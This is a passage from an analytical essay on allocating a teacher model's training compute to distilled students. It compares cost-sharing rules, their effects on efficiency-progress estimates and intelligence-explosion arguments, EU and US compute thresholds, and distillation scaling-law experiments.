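If every user needs the same amount, all terms after *c*₁/*n* are zero, and the formula again gives an equal split.

Suppose 30 of the 50 students would have done just as well with a copy of the teacher saved after 5 trillion training tokens. Training to that point takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which all 50 students share equally, at 2.4 × 10²³ each. The 20 that need the finished teacher also share the remaining 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 1.2 × 10²⁴ each. Each of those 20 is therefore charged 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, six times as much as each of the other 30.

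### The stand-alone test

Any rule for dividing the teacher's training compute should pass the stand-alone test, which means charging no student more compute than it would take to make that student without the others. Young and colleagues justify the test by the need for cooperation, since a town has no reason to join a shared water supply if building its own would cost less.

A developer with no other students in mind could match the fictional student in two ways. Training a teacher just for this student would take 3.77 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Training a 70-billion-parameter model without a teacher, as another developer did a year earlier, would take 6.3 × 10²⁴. The smaller figure is the limit, so the full charge fails the test by a factor of six. The average charge passes with 10 students, at 5.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but fails with five, at 8.90 × 10²⁴. A failure means the students alone did not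 justify training the teacher. Either the teacher had other users who should be charged for part of its training, or the developer could have saved compute by not distilling.

A third possibility is that the developer needed a small model. The 70-billion-parameter model matches the student's capability but takes far more compute to run. If the model must have 8 billion parameters, the limit is the compute needed to train a model of that size to the same capability without a teacher. That could be much more than 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and perhaps no amount of compute would be enough.

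The test applies to groups as well as to single students. Faulhaber defined it and its counterpart, the incremental cost test, for regulated companies, and returned to them thirty years later in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005) because people so often misapplied them. The incremental cost test requires each group's charges to be at least the amount the group adds to the total cost. When all the charges add up to the total cost, the two tests are equivalent. In the water example, two of the towns add $9.1 million to the cost of serving the third alone. If they paid less than that, the third town would have to pay more than the $1.5 million it would spend on its own supply.

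The Shapley value does not always pass the group test. When Young and colleagues applied it to a water system in southern Sweden, it charged three groups of municipalities together 430,000 kronor more than the 27.26 million they would have paid to build a system without the rest. But Thomson shows that it always passes for costs like the airport's. A teacher's training has the same structure if the only alternative is to train another teacher like it. Any *k* of the *n* students are then charged *k*/*n* of *T*, which is never more than the *T* needed to train a teacher for them alone.

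Equal shares can bring a student's total above the compute needed to train an equally capable model without a teacher. Suppose one of the 50 students is weak enough that a developer could match it with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training. Running the teacher and a fiftieth of *T* already add up to 2.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before any of that student's own training.

The test only sets limits on the charge. If customers would have paid for the teacher anyway, any charge to the fictional student from 1.70 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP passes. Both the marginal charge and the average charge for 10 or more students are in that range.

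### Counting the students

The average charge falls as a teacher gains students. If the fictional teacher has 10 students at first and 50 two years later, the charge on each of the first 10 falls from 5.30 × 10²⁴ to 2.42 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though those models have not changed. In the literature on cost sharing, it is a virtue if newcomers never increase what existing users pay, and Thomson finds that most of the standard rules have this property. The property is less desirable in a measure of efficiency, because a model's training compute should not depend on what other people did later.

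One way to avoid revisions is to use the number of students that exist when each new one comes out. The first student is then charged all of *T*, the second half, the third a third, and so on. By the fiftieth, the total charged is *T* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50), or 4.5 times the teacher's training compute. Another way is to fix *n* with a forecast. If the developer expects 50 students and makes only 10, 80% of the teacher's training goes uncharged.

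What counts as a student is also unclear. A developer may distil dozens of trial models and release three. Outsiders may train on the teacher's answers without telling anyone. Suppose two companies share a teacher, and one releases nine sizes of its model while the other releases one. Splitting *T* equally among the models charges the second company 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but splitting it equally between the companies charges it 1.8 × 10²⁵.

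The effect of the number of students depends on the kind of distillation. When the student matches logits on every token, *R* is so large that going from 50 to 500 students lowers the total only from 2.42 × 10²⁴ to 1.77 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher had instead generated 4 billion tokens for the last stage of the student's training, *R* would be only 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Going from 50 to 500 students would then lower the total from 8.2 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of almost five.

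### Weighting by usage

An equal split among students leaves out the teacher's customers, who should be charged part of *T* because they use the model too. Adding them to the count does not work well. If all customers count as one more user, each student's share of *T* barely changes, from 1/50 to 1/51. If each customer counts separately and the teacher has millions of them, the students' share falls to almost zero.

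Dividing *T* by usage avoids this problem. Thomson describes versions of the standard rules in which users pay in proportion to weights, and gives the example of ranchers who share an irrigation ditch but water different areas of land. For a teacher, a natural weight is the number of tokens it processes for each user:

charge = *S* + *R* + *T* × (tokens processed for the student / all tokens processed after training).

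Suppose the fictional teacher processes 1,000 trillion tokens over its working life, including 2 trillion for the student. The student is then charged 0.2% of *T*, or 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, which brings its total to 1.77 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If all 50 students use 2 trillion tokens each, together they account for 10% of the teacher's training compute, and customers account for the other 90%. If the teacher had no customers, each student would again be charged a fiftieth of *T*.

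But tokens are a poor measure of how much a student benefits. A student trained on 4 billion tokens written by the teacher would be charged only 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of the teacher's training, 500 times less than the student that matched logits, even if it learned just as much. Ekvall discusses the same problem for factories that make several products, whose environmental damage can be divided among the products by weight, energy or price. One advantage of price is its link to expected profit, which is usually the reason for building the factory. If the fictional developer expected a tenth of its profit from the teacher to come through the small student, that student would be charged 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the teacher's training, 50 times its share by tokens. Prices change, so Ekvall suggests averaging them over several years.

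A share based on usage can also fail the stand-alone test. In the Swedish case, dividing the cost by water demand would have charged Malmö and two neighbouring municipalities 28.5 million kronor for a supply they could have built themselves for 20.8 million. The fictional student's share could also fail the test if it were calculated too early. If the teacher had processed only 10 trillion tokens by the student's release, the student's 2 trillion would be 20% of the total, and its charge would be 8.90 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the 6.3 × 10²⁴ needed without a teacher.

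Young and colleagues describe a method, used for reservoirs in the United States, that avoids this for individual users. Each user first pays its marginal cost, and the users then divide the rest in proportion to what each saves by taking part. The fictional student saves 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the difference between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and its marginal charge. But they think this method may be one of the worst for fairness, partly because a user's bill can fall when the total cost rises. In the Swedish case, a cost overrun of 4 million kronor would have reduced one group's payment by 160,000 kronor.

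Usage weighting also requires information that outsiders rarely have. Only the developer of a closed teacher knows how many tokens it has processed, and nobody knows the total for a teacher whose weights anyone can download.

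## Matching the charge to the question being asked

The choice of charge changes the fictional student's total by a factor of nearly 400, so the right charge depends on what the total is for. Someone planning to catch up with an existing model needs a different figure from someone measuring progress at the frontier, adding up the compute behind a family of models, or deciding which models a law should cover.

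### What a newcomer needs to match an existing model

For catch-up progress, a newcomer doesn't have to train a teacher if it can use one that someone else has already trained. The table shows what a newcomer would need to match the fictional student with different kinds of access.

| What the newcomer can get | What the newcomer's route requires | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Stored logits for all the training text | Training the student | 9.6 × 10²² |
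| Text from the teacher through an API | Training the student, and having the teacher write 4 billion tokens | 9.9 × 10²² |
| The teacher's weights | Training the student, and running the teacher on 2 trillion tokens | 1.70 × 10²⁴ |
| Nothing | Training a 70-billion-parameter model without a teacher | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

An API is a paid service that lets customers send text to a model and receive its answers. The API row is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that the student learns as much from 4 billion tokens of text as from logits on 2 trillion tokens.

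The first row is the zero charge, and the next two are marginal charges for different kinds of distillation. For a newcomer with no access, the relevant figure is usually the compute needed without distillation. The full charge applies only if the newcomer needs a small model and can't make one that good any other way.

Llama 4 Maverick shows why access to the teacher model matters. No outsider could have distilled a model from Behemoth while Meta was still training it, so Maverick's own 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't measure the compute a newcomer would have needed at the time.

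Epoch AI points out that leading developers could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell access only to selected customers. In an April 2026 essay, it guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs lets other developers come close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics.

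### What to charge an API customer

When a customer buys a teacher's outputs through an API, the provider supplies the compute. The compute used to run the teacher should still be charged to the student, just as if the customer had run it. This includes the compute used to process the customer's prompts and to generate answers the customer later discards. The charge is the same whether or not the provider allowed its outputs to be used for training, though that permission affects whether other newcomers can rely on the same method.

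It is less obvious whether the customer's student should also bear part of the teacher's training, since API prices presumably help to pay for it. Under usage weighting, the answer makes little difference for a popular teacher. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running does, so a usage-weighted share of the training increases the compute for running the teacher by the fraction

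3 × tokens used to train the teacher / tokens the teacher processes over its working life.

For the fictional teacher, with 15 trillion training tokens and 1,000 trillion tokens of later use, adding a share of the training compute to the compute for running it increases the charge by 4.5%. If the developer withdrew the teacher after only 10 trillion tokens of use, that share would be 4.5 times the compute for running it.

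The marginal charge is the better choice for the newcomer's question, because the teacher has already been trained and buying some of its text doesn't cause more training. The price of that text is a poor substitute for a compute estimate, because it also covers staff, research and profit, and some providers may sell below cost.

### The dispute over excluding distilled models

Researchers disagree about whether distilled models belong in estimates of progress at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale, then estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability was falling. Its main estimate excludes distilled models because it relates a model's capability to the compute in its final training run, and a teacher's compute could distort that relationship.

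Their method shows how the distortion could arise. They assume capability rises by a fixed amount whenever training compute grows tenfold. They measure that amount within families of models trained the same way, such as Meta's Llama models, and use it to convert each year's improvement in training methods into an equivalent amount of compute.

Suppose the larger of two models in a family used ten times as much compute as the smaller one and scored 0.4 units higher. If better methods add 0.3 units a year, a year of progress is equivalent to using about 5.6 times as much compute (10^(0.3/0.4)). Now suppose distillation raised the smaller model's score by 0.1 units. Ten times the compute then seems to add only 0.3 units, so the same year of progress seems equivalent to using ten times as much compute.

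The December 2025 post that put catch-up progress at 60× a year calls the exclusion unprincipled. It argues that developers will by default use existing models to train later ones, whether by copying logits, generating text or having the models help with research and engineering. It allows for cases where developers can't use each other's models, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

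The objection to dropping distilled models is right for catch-up progress. Distillation may be the option that takes a newcomer the least compute, so leaving out distilled models overstates how much compute the newcomer needs. But the objection doesn't justify charging nothing for the teacher, because an analyst can keep a distilled model in the data and still add the compute used to run its teacher. The post uses Epoch's compute figures, which leave that out. The omission hardly matters for the students of DeepSeek's R1, because generating their training text took so little compute, but it could matter a great deal for a student that matched its teacher's logits on every token.

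The exception for access also needs more weight than the post gives it. When a company distils a small model from its own closed teacher, it can use logits that outsiders never see. The small model shows how little compute that company needs to reproduce a capability, but a newcomer may need much more. A catch-up curve should include such a student at its marginal charge only if outsiders could have used the same kind of teacher outputs when the student was trained. Otherwise, it should use the compute of whichever method open to outsiders required the least.

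Excluding distilled models makes more sense for the question Ho and colleagues were asking, but they acknowledge that it is hard. Developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have been partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5. Many recent models also trained on synthetic text, and there is no obvious threshold for excluding them.

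Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the distilled models included, and the estimated fall in required compute was about 5× a year instead of 6×. This is only weak evidence that distillation has little effect, because the uncertainty in each estimate is far larger than the difference between them. The dataset that excluded distilled models also probably still contained some whose developers hadn't disclosed the distillation. In addition, the method follows the most capable models over time, and small distilled models are rarely among those. Neither analysis added any of the teacher's training compute to the student's.

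### How fast the frontier would advance on fixed compute

Frontier progress has to come from better methods on the same compute. Distilling an existing model can't advance the frontier by itself, because no stronger model exists to act as the teacher. If a new student needs a new teacher, training both has to fit within the same compute budget, so the student should be charged for all of the teacher's training compute.

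The fictional numbers show how misleading the zero charge can be here. If the student's 66-fold saving over the earlier 70-billion-parameter model were a general gain in efficiency, a developer with the earlier model's budget of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could now match an old-style run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do so, the developer would have to spend the whole budget on a student and find a suitable teacher for it. Training the fictional teacher took 375 times as much compute as training its student. At that ratio, the new teacher would take 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, far more than the developer's budget.

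A developer with a fixed yearly budget can distil from last year's best model at only the marginal charge, because that model is still available. Matching last year's level then takes less compute, and the developer can use the compute saved to improve on it. The gain is limited, because a student that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to become much better than the teacher overall.

A student can sometimes outperform its teacher if the developer checks and selects the teacher's answers. Abdin and colleagues report that phi-4 surpassed its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions. Some of that improvement came from Microsoft's methods for producing and selecting data. That part counts as frontier progress if it remains after charging for the compute those methods used.

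### What this means for a software intelligence explosion

The fixed-compute question is central to arguments about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and find better methods, which produce better AI researchers, and so on, without much more hardware. Epoch AI explains that the usual models of this process depend on the returns to software research, *r*, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2^*r*. Improvements accelerate if *r* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

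Analysts estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so a higher estimate of the rate of software progress makes an explosion look more likely. An Epoch article notes that earlier work assumed efficiency gains of 3× a year, and gives a current best guess of about 10×. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, moving from 3× to 10× multiplies *r* by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

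If some of the 10× comes from distilled models that weren't charged for their teachers' training compute, part of that increase in *r* is spurious. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst found *r* = 1.5 using a gain of 10× a year, and that charging for the teachers reduced the gain to 3×. Then *r* would fall to about 0.7, and the model would now predict that progress fizzles out.

Epoch also argues that many past gains came from methods that work best at larger scales, so fast software progress would be hard to sustain without more training compute. Distillation from ever larger teachers has a similar limit, because training those teachers also takes more compute. Better data from other sources might avoid this limit. Epoch mentions that better reinforcement learning environments might drive an explosion, though it doesn't know how far that could go.

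Distillation could still contribute to an explosion by reducing the compute needed to run AI researchers. The fictional student takes 50 times less compute per token than its teacher, so a company could run about 50 times as many copies on the same hardware. But the student is a weaker researcher, and 50 copies of it might achieve less than one copy of the teacher. The marginal charge is appropriate when estimating this effect if the company already has the teacher.

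### How much compute a family of models used

To find the compute behind a whole family, the analyst can add up every training run once, plus the compute used to run the teacher, without dividing the teacher's training among the students. For the fictional teacher and 50 students that each need separate logits, the total is 1.21 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all 50 train on the same stored logits, it falls to 4.2 × 10²⁵. Charging the students nothing for the teacher gives a total of only 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in either case. The average charge is useful when someone also wants a figure for each model.

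Because Behemoth and Maverick were codistilled, an analyst should count their shared forward passes only once. The published GPU-hours for Llama 4 leave Behemoth out altogether, which is a much larger error than counting those passes twice.

Even a complete list of training runs can leave out most of the compute a developer used. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use more of their compute for experiments than for anything else. Someone studying a company's energy use or chip needs should include those experiments, along with the compute used to serve customers.

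### Which models a law should cover

Before choosing a charge, lawmakers need to decide what a compute threshold is for. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want to find the first models to reach a new scale, and so learn what is coming, or to cover every model at a given level of capability. They recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total is reasonable for that purpose, as long as the law covers the teacher separately.

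None of the possible charges works well for covering every model with a given capability. Charging none of the teacher's training compute makes the fictional student look far less capable than it is. Charging all of it puts every student of the same teacher above 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even one too weak to pose any serious risk. Regulators would learn more by testing the students directly.

#### The EU AI Act

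Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties as a result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what providers should count toward that threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

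Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, they should include the compute used to generate it, even for samples they discard. They can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. They can also leave out the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation.

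The guidelines do not specifically mention running a teacher to produce logits, but their exception for distillation covers only the teacher's training, so that compute probably counts under the general rule. The result is close to the marginal charge and gives the fictional student 1.70 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. A pruned copy of the teacher would be above the threshold, because providers must include the compute used to train any reused weights, as Epoch's database does.

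A provider that buys training text through an API will find this rule hard to follow. The text usually isn't public, so the compute used to generate it should count, but the seller may not disclose the size of its model. The Commission still expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

Classifying the student is also harder when a provider distils its own model. The European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, and names distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. If the fictional student counts as a version of its teacher, it belongs to a model already over the threshold, but if it counts as a new model, the exception for parent models applies and it stays below. The case for treating it as a new model would be stronger if another company had trained it with the same compute.

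The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, providers count only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. The fictional student's own training run used 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. If running the teacher also counts as a direct contribution, the total is 17 times the threshold. Even if it doesn't, the law could still apply to the student, because a capable model below the threshold can qualify as general-purpose.

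#### The United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its main reporting rule. According to an essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy team, the order counted pre-training and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. Under that accounting, a student trained on a teacher's text is charged for none of the teacher's training compute.

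New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally took a different approach. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the 2025 text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered smaller models distilled from those models or their outputs, if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. The law could therefore cover a student because of its teacher, without anyone having to allocate the teacher's training compute.

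Even so, many small students would have fallen below the minimum cost. At $2 per GPU-hour and 400 trillion FLOP per second, training the fictional student would cost about $130,000. Adding the cost of running its teacher would bring the total to about $2.4 million, less than half the minimum.

Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no longer mentions distillation. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording might cover a pruned copy of a frontier model, but a student trained from random parameters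 would probably have to exceed the threshold in its own training.

Companies that only use other developers' models, including through an API, are not frontier developers under the amended law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that trains a student model on API outputs does more than use someone else's model, but it becomes a frontier developer only if it trains a model above the threshold.

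California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has the same gap. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York adopted California's definition of which models to cover. So neither law now covers distilled models as a category. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. A California State Assembly committee analysis adds that the state's Department of Technology may advise the Legislature on changing the law's scope.

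The amended New York law still covers a company's large teacher, even if it is used only internally. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of that use and regularly send the state a summary. But it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A company could therefore keep its teacher private, release only distilled students below the threshold, and perhaps never have to publish a transparency report about any of them.

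## Testing whether distillation still saves compute once the teacher is charged

Distillation saves compute only if the student learns enough from its teacher to offset the teacher's compute, and only experiments can show whether it does. Busbridge and colleagues ran what they believe was the largest controlled study of the question. They trained hundreds of models with and without teachers, fitted an equation to the results, and used it to find the best use of a compute budget under each rule for counting the teacher's compute.

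### The experiments

The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web pages. The students learned only by matching their teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of 1, on text the teachers had not trained on.

A student's quality could depend on the size and training of both the student and its teacher, so Busbridge and colleagues varied these separately. In one set of runs, they used six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed training budget. They gave each student one of four compute budgets and varied the students' size, so larger students trained on fewer tokens. In another set, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers' size in the same way. A third set combined ten teachers with students of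 five sizes. In total, they fitted their equation to 697 distilled models, and to 73 ordinary ones for comparison.

In the runs with fixed students, the teacher's size and training tokens affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher trained for a long time was as good as a large one trained briefly if the two had the same loss.

### The fitted law

For a model trained without a teacher, the fitted loss is

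*L*₀ = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ.

*E* is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as parameters and tokens increase. For a student, the law is

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁) × (*A*/*N*ₛ^α + *B*/*D*ₛ^β)^γ,

where *L*ₜ is the teacher's loss and *L*₀ is the loss the student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher.

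| | *A* | *B* | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a teacher | 3,355 | 18,186 | 0.408 | 0.431 | 0.452 |
| With a teacher | 2,243 | 24,181 | 0.321 | 0.637 | 0.764 |

The other fitted values are *E* = 1.220, *c*₀ = 2.549, *c*₁ = 522.6, *f*₁ = 0.090 and *d*₁ = 1.315.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a loss of *L*ₜ. Everything after the plus sign is the penalty for copying imperfectly. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger and trains on more tokens, as in ordinary training. The factor *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The factor in square brackets compares the teacher with how well the student could do without it. This factor is close to 1 when the teacher is much better, and falls towards zero as the teacher gets weaker, because a student can copy a weak teacher almost exactly.

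The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used in the fit. However, Busbridge and colleagues observed that some students larger than their teachers reached a lower loss than the teacher. The law can't predict this because the penalty is always positive.

Applying the law to the fictional 8-billion-parameter student gives the losses below. The 400-billion-parameter teacher comes from the running example, and the 30-billion-parameter teacher also trains on 15 trillion tokens.

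| Student's training tokens | Loss without a teacher | Loss with the 400-billion teacher | Loss with a 30-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 500 billion | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| 2 trillion | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.87 |

These are large extrapolations, since the bigger teacher has over 30 times as many parameters as any model in the study. The differences in the bottom row are also no larger than the law's 1% error. Still, as in the experiments, a teacher helps most when the student trains on little text, and the advantage disappears as the student trains for longer.

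### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In the table, the 400-billion-parameter teacher does no better than a teacher less than a tenth its size. Beyond some point, improving the teacher stops helping the student and then makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. In Busbridge and colleagues' runs, the mismatch between each student's probabilities and its teacher's kept growing as the teachers improved, until it cancelled out the benefit of a better teacher.

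They also proved that the effect occurs in a simple mathematical model. Suppose the target is a sum of many patterns, of which the teacher can represent the first *m* and the student the first *n*. Each has a limit on the total weight it can give its patterns. As long as *m* is smaller than *n*, a more capable teacher helps the student. Once *m* passes *n*, the teacher puts some of its limited weight on patterns the student can't represent, which leaves less for the patterns the student can. The student copies these weakened patterns and ends up further from the target.

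Small neural networks behaved the same way on an invented task that mixed easy and hard cases. A mid-sized student did best with a mid-sized teacher, and training a large teacher on more data also eventually hurt the student. The capacity gap therefore depends on both the teacher's size and how much it has learned. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* had proposed that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues treat that rule as a special case that holds when every teacher trains on the best number of tokens for its size.

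Because of the capacity gap, a teacher's training compute is a poor guide to how much its student gained. Under the fitted law, the best teacher for the fictional student trained on 2 trillion tokens is about as good as the 30-billion-parameter one. Training that teacher would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The additional 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP spent on the teacher actually used did nothing for this student.

### Results under each charge

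Busbridge and colleagues used the law to look for the combination of teacher and training tokens that gave a student of fixed size the lowest loss for a given total budget. They did this four times, counting different parts of the teacher's compute each time.

| Teacher compute counted | Charge | Best teacher | Compared with training without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zero | Any with the ideal loss for the student | Better at small budgets, equal at large ones |
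| Running it | Marginal | Small, but trained on as much text as possible | Better at small budgets, equal at large ones |
| Training it | None of the usual ones | Trained on about 20 tokens per parameter | Never better |
| Both | Full | Slightly larger than the student | Never better |

When the teacher's training compute was not counted, distillation outperformed ordinary training until the compute budget reached a certain level, which was higher for larger students. A model of fixed size has a lowest loss it can reach, however it trains. A good teacher helps the student approach that limit sooner but doesn't lower it, so ordinary training eventually catches up. Larger models take longer to approach their limit, so a teacher can help them for longer. Very close to the limit, distillation took more compute than ordinary training, and Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with a teacher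 and switching to ordinary training later.

The results for the marginal charge are more favourable than a real developer could expect. Because that scenario charged nothing for the teacher's training, the best teacher in the calculation was one trained on 10¹⁷ tokens, the most allowed. That is thousands of times the 15 trillion tokens the fictional teacher trained on. A real teacher with the same loss would have to be larger, so running it would take more compute.

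In the 160-billion-token row of the earlier table, training the student takes 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Without a teacher, the student would need roughly 400 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, to reach the same loss. If none of the teacher's compute is charged, distillation therefore reduces compute by a factor of about 2.6. Adding the compute to run the 30-billion-parameter teacher brings the total to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to breaking even. With the 400-billion-parameter teacher, the total is 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than six times what ordinary training would take.

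When the teacher's training compute was charged to a single student, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation at every budget and for every student size. Busbridge and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because otherwise training two models would lower one model's loss more than spending the same compute on training that model directly. This reasoning is less convincing for test scores than for loss, which ordinary training directly minimises. The ICML version of the paper is a little more cautious, calling training without a teacher "generally preferable" in this case.

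One passage in the appendix contradicts this result. It states that distilling a 500-million-parameter student takes about three quarters of the compute that ordinary training needs, and distilling a 10-billion-parameter student about half, and it labels both figures as including the teacher's training. But the preceding paragraph says that distillation always takes more compute when the teacher's training is counted. The label is probably a mistake, and the savings probably apply when the teacher's training is not counted.

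#### Why the best teacher is small

Under the full charge, the teacher's compute is 6*N*ₜ*D*ₜ + 2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ, and the best teacher is small. Adding parameters to the teacher raises both terms, because the developer has to run the larger teacher on every token the student sees, while training the teacher on more tokens raises only the first. With a large budget, the student trains on so many tokens that improving the teacher takes less compute with more training than with more parameters.

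The full charge therefore overstates the compute needed to produce the fictional student. A developer who wanted only that student would use a much smaller teacher or, if the law is right, no teacher.

### How many students justify a teacher

Training a teacher can still save compute if enough students share it. Let *C* be the compute needed to reach the student's capability without a teacher. With *S*, *R* and *T* again standing for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher, *n* students take *T* + *n*(*S* + *R*) FLOP with distillation and *nC* without it. Distillation takes no more compute when

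*T* + *n*(*S* + *R*) ≤ *nC*,

which rearranges to

*n* ≥ *T* / (*C* − *S* − *R*).

This formula gives the break-even number of students, at which their combined savings equal the teacher's training compute. The denominator is what each student saves once the teacher exists. For the fictional student, the saving is 6.3 × 10²⁴ − 9.6 × 10²² − 1.6 × 10²⁴, or 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing 3.6 × 10²⁵ by that gives 7.8, so the developer needs eight students. Eight is also the smallest number for which the average charge passes the stand-alone test.

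If all the students train on the same stored logits, the developer runs the teacher only once. The condition becomes *n* ≥ (*T* + *R*) / (*C* − *S*), which lowers the minimum from eight students to seven. Charging part of the teacher's training to customer use makes a much bigger difference. If that share is 90%, the students have to cover only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one student is enough.

The result depends heavily on *C*, which is the hardest number to estimate. In the example, *C* comes from a 70-billion-parameter model trained a year earlier. Under the fitted law, such a model has a loss of 1.66, while an 8-billion-parameter model can't get below 1.81 even with unlimited text. If the fictional student really matches the older model, something besides matching logits must have helped, perhaps better data or a better training method. Or the two models might be equal only on certain tests.

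If better data and methods alone would have let the developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, *C* should be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each student then saves only 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the break-even number rises from eight to 90. If better data and methods would have cut the compute to a quarter, *C* is less than *S* + *R*, and no number of students would justify the teacher unless they shared logits. Comparing distilled models with an old model trained without a teacher therefore favors distillation, because it credits the teacher with all the other improvements made in the meantime.

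NVIDIA's Minitron models are a real example of the same arithmetic. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that making the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models from a 15-billion-parameter one took up to 40 times fewer training tokens per model than training from scratch. But the compute saving for the whole family of three was only 1.8 times. The two figures agree. If training from scratch takes one unit of compute per billion parameters, training the three models separately takes 27 units. Training the largest from scratch and the other two on a fortieth of the tokens takes 15.3 units, about 1.8 times less.

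Including the compute for running the teacher would raise the total to about 15.6 units, which hardly changes the saving. But if NVIDIA had wanted only the two smaller models, training them from scratch would have taken 12 units, less than training the teacher alone. So distillation saved compute here because NVIDIA wanted the large model too. The students also started with parameters from the teacher, a case the fitted law doesn't cover.

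### Later tests of the law

Lu and Liu (2026) check the law most directly in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and used each to distil a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. They too found a capacity gap. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's average accuracy on 15 tests rose by 4.3% when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% when it had trained on 300 billion. A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, also produced a 4.3% gain.

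Lu and Liu disagree with Busbridge and colleagues on two points. Lu and Liu usually got better students by combining the teacher's probabilities with the actual next token, while Busbridge and colleagues found that matching the teacher alone did about as well. Lu and Liu also found that a teacher's loss predicts how well the student fits more text of the same kind, but not how well it does on other text or on tests. The law is therefore a limited guide to capability, since a student can improve more on tests than its loss would predict.

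Their percentages leave out the teachers' training compute, because they compare students trained on the same number of tokens. We can add that compute using their own results. Without a teacher, the student scored 40.1%, so a relative gain of 4.3% brings it to about 41.8%. An ordinary model of the same size scored 41.9% after training on 80 billion tokens, which takes 1.6 times the student's compute.

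| Teacher that raised the score by 4.3% | Zero charge | Marginal charge | Full charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

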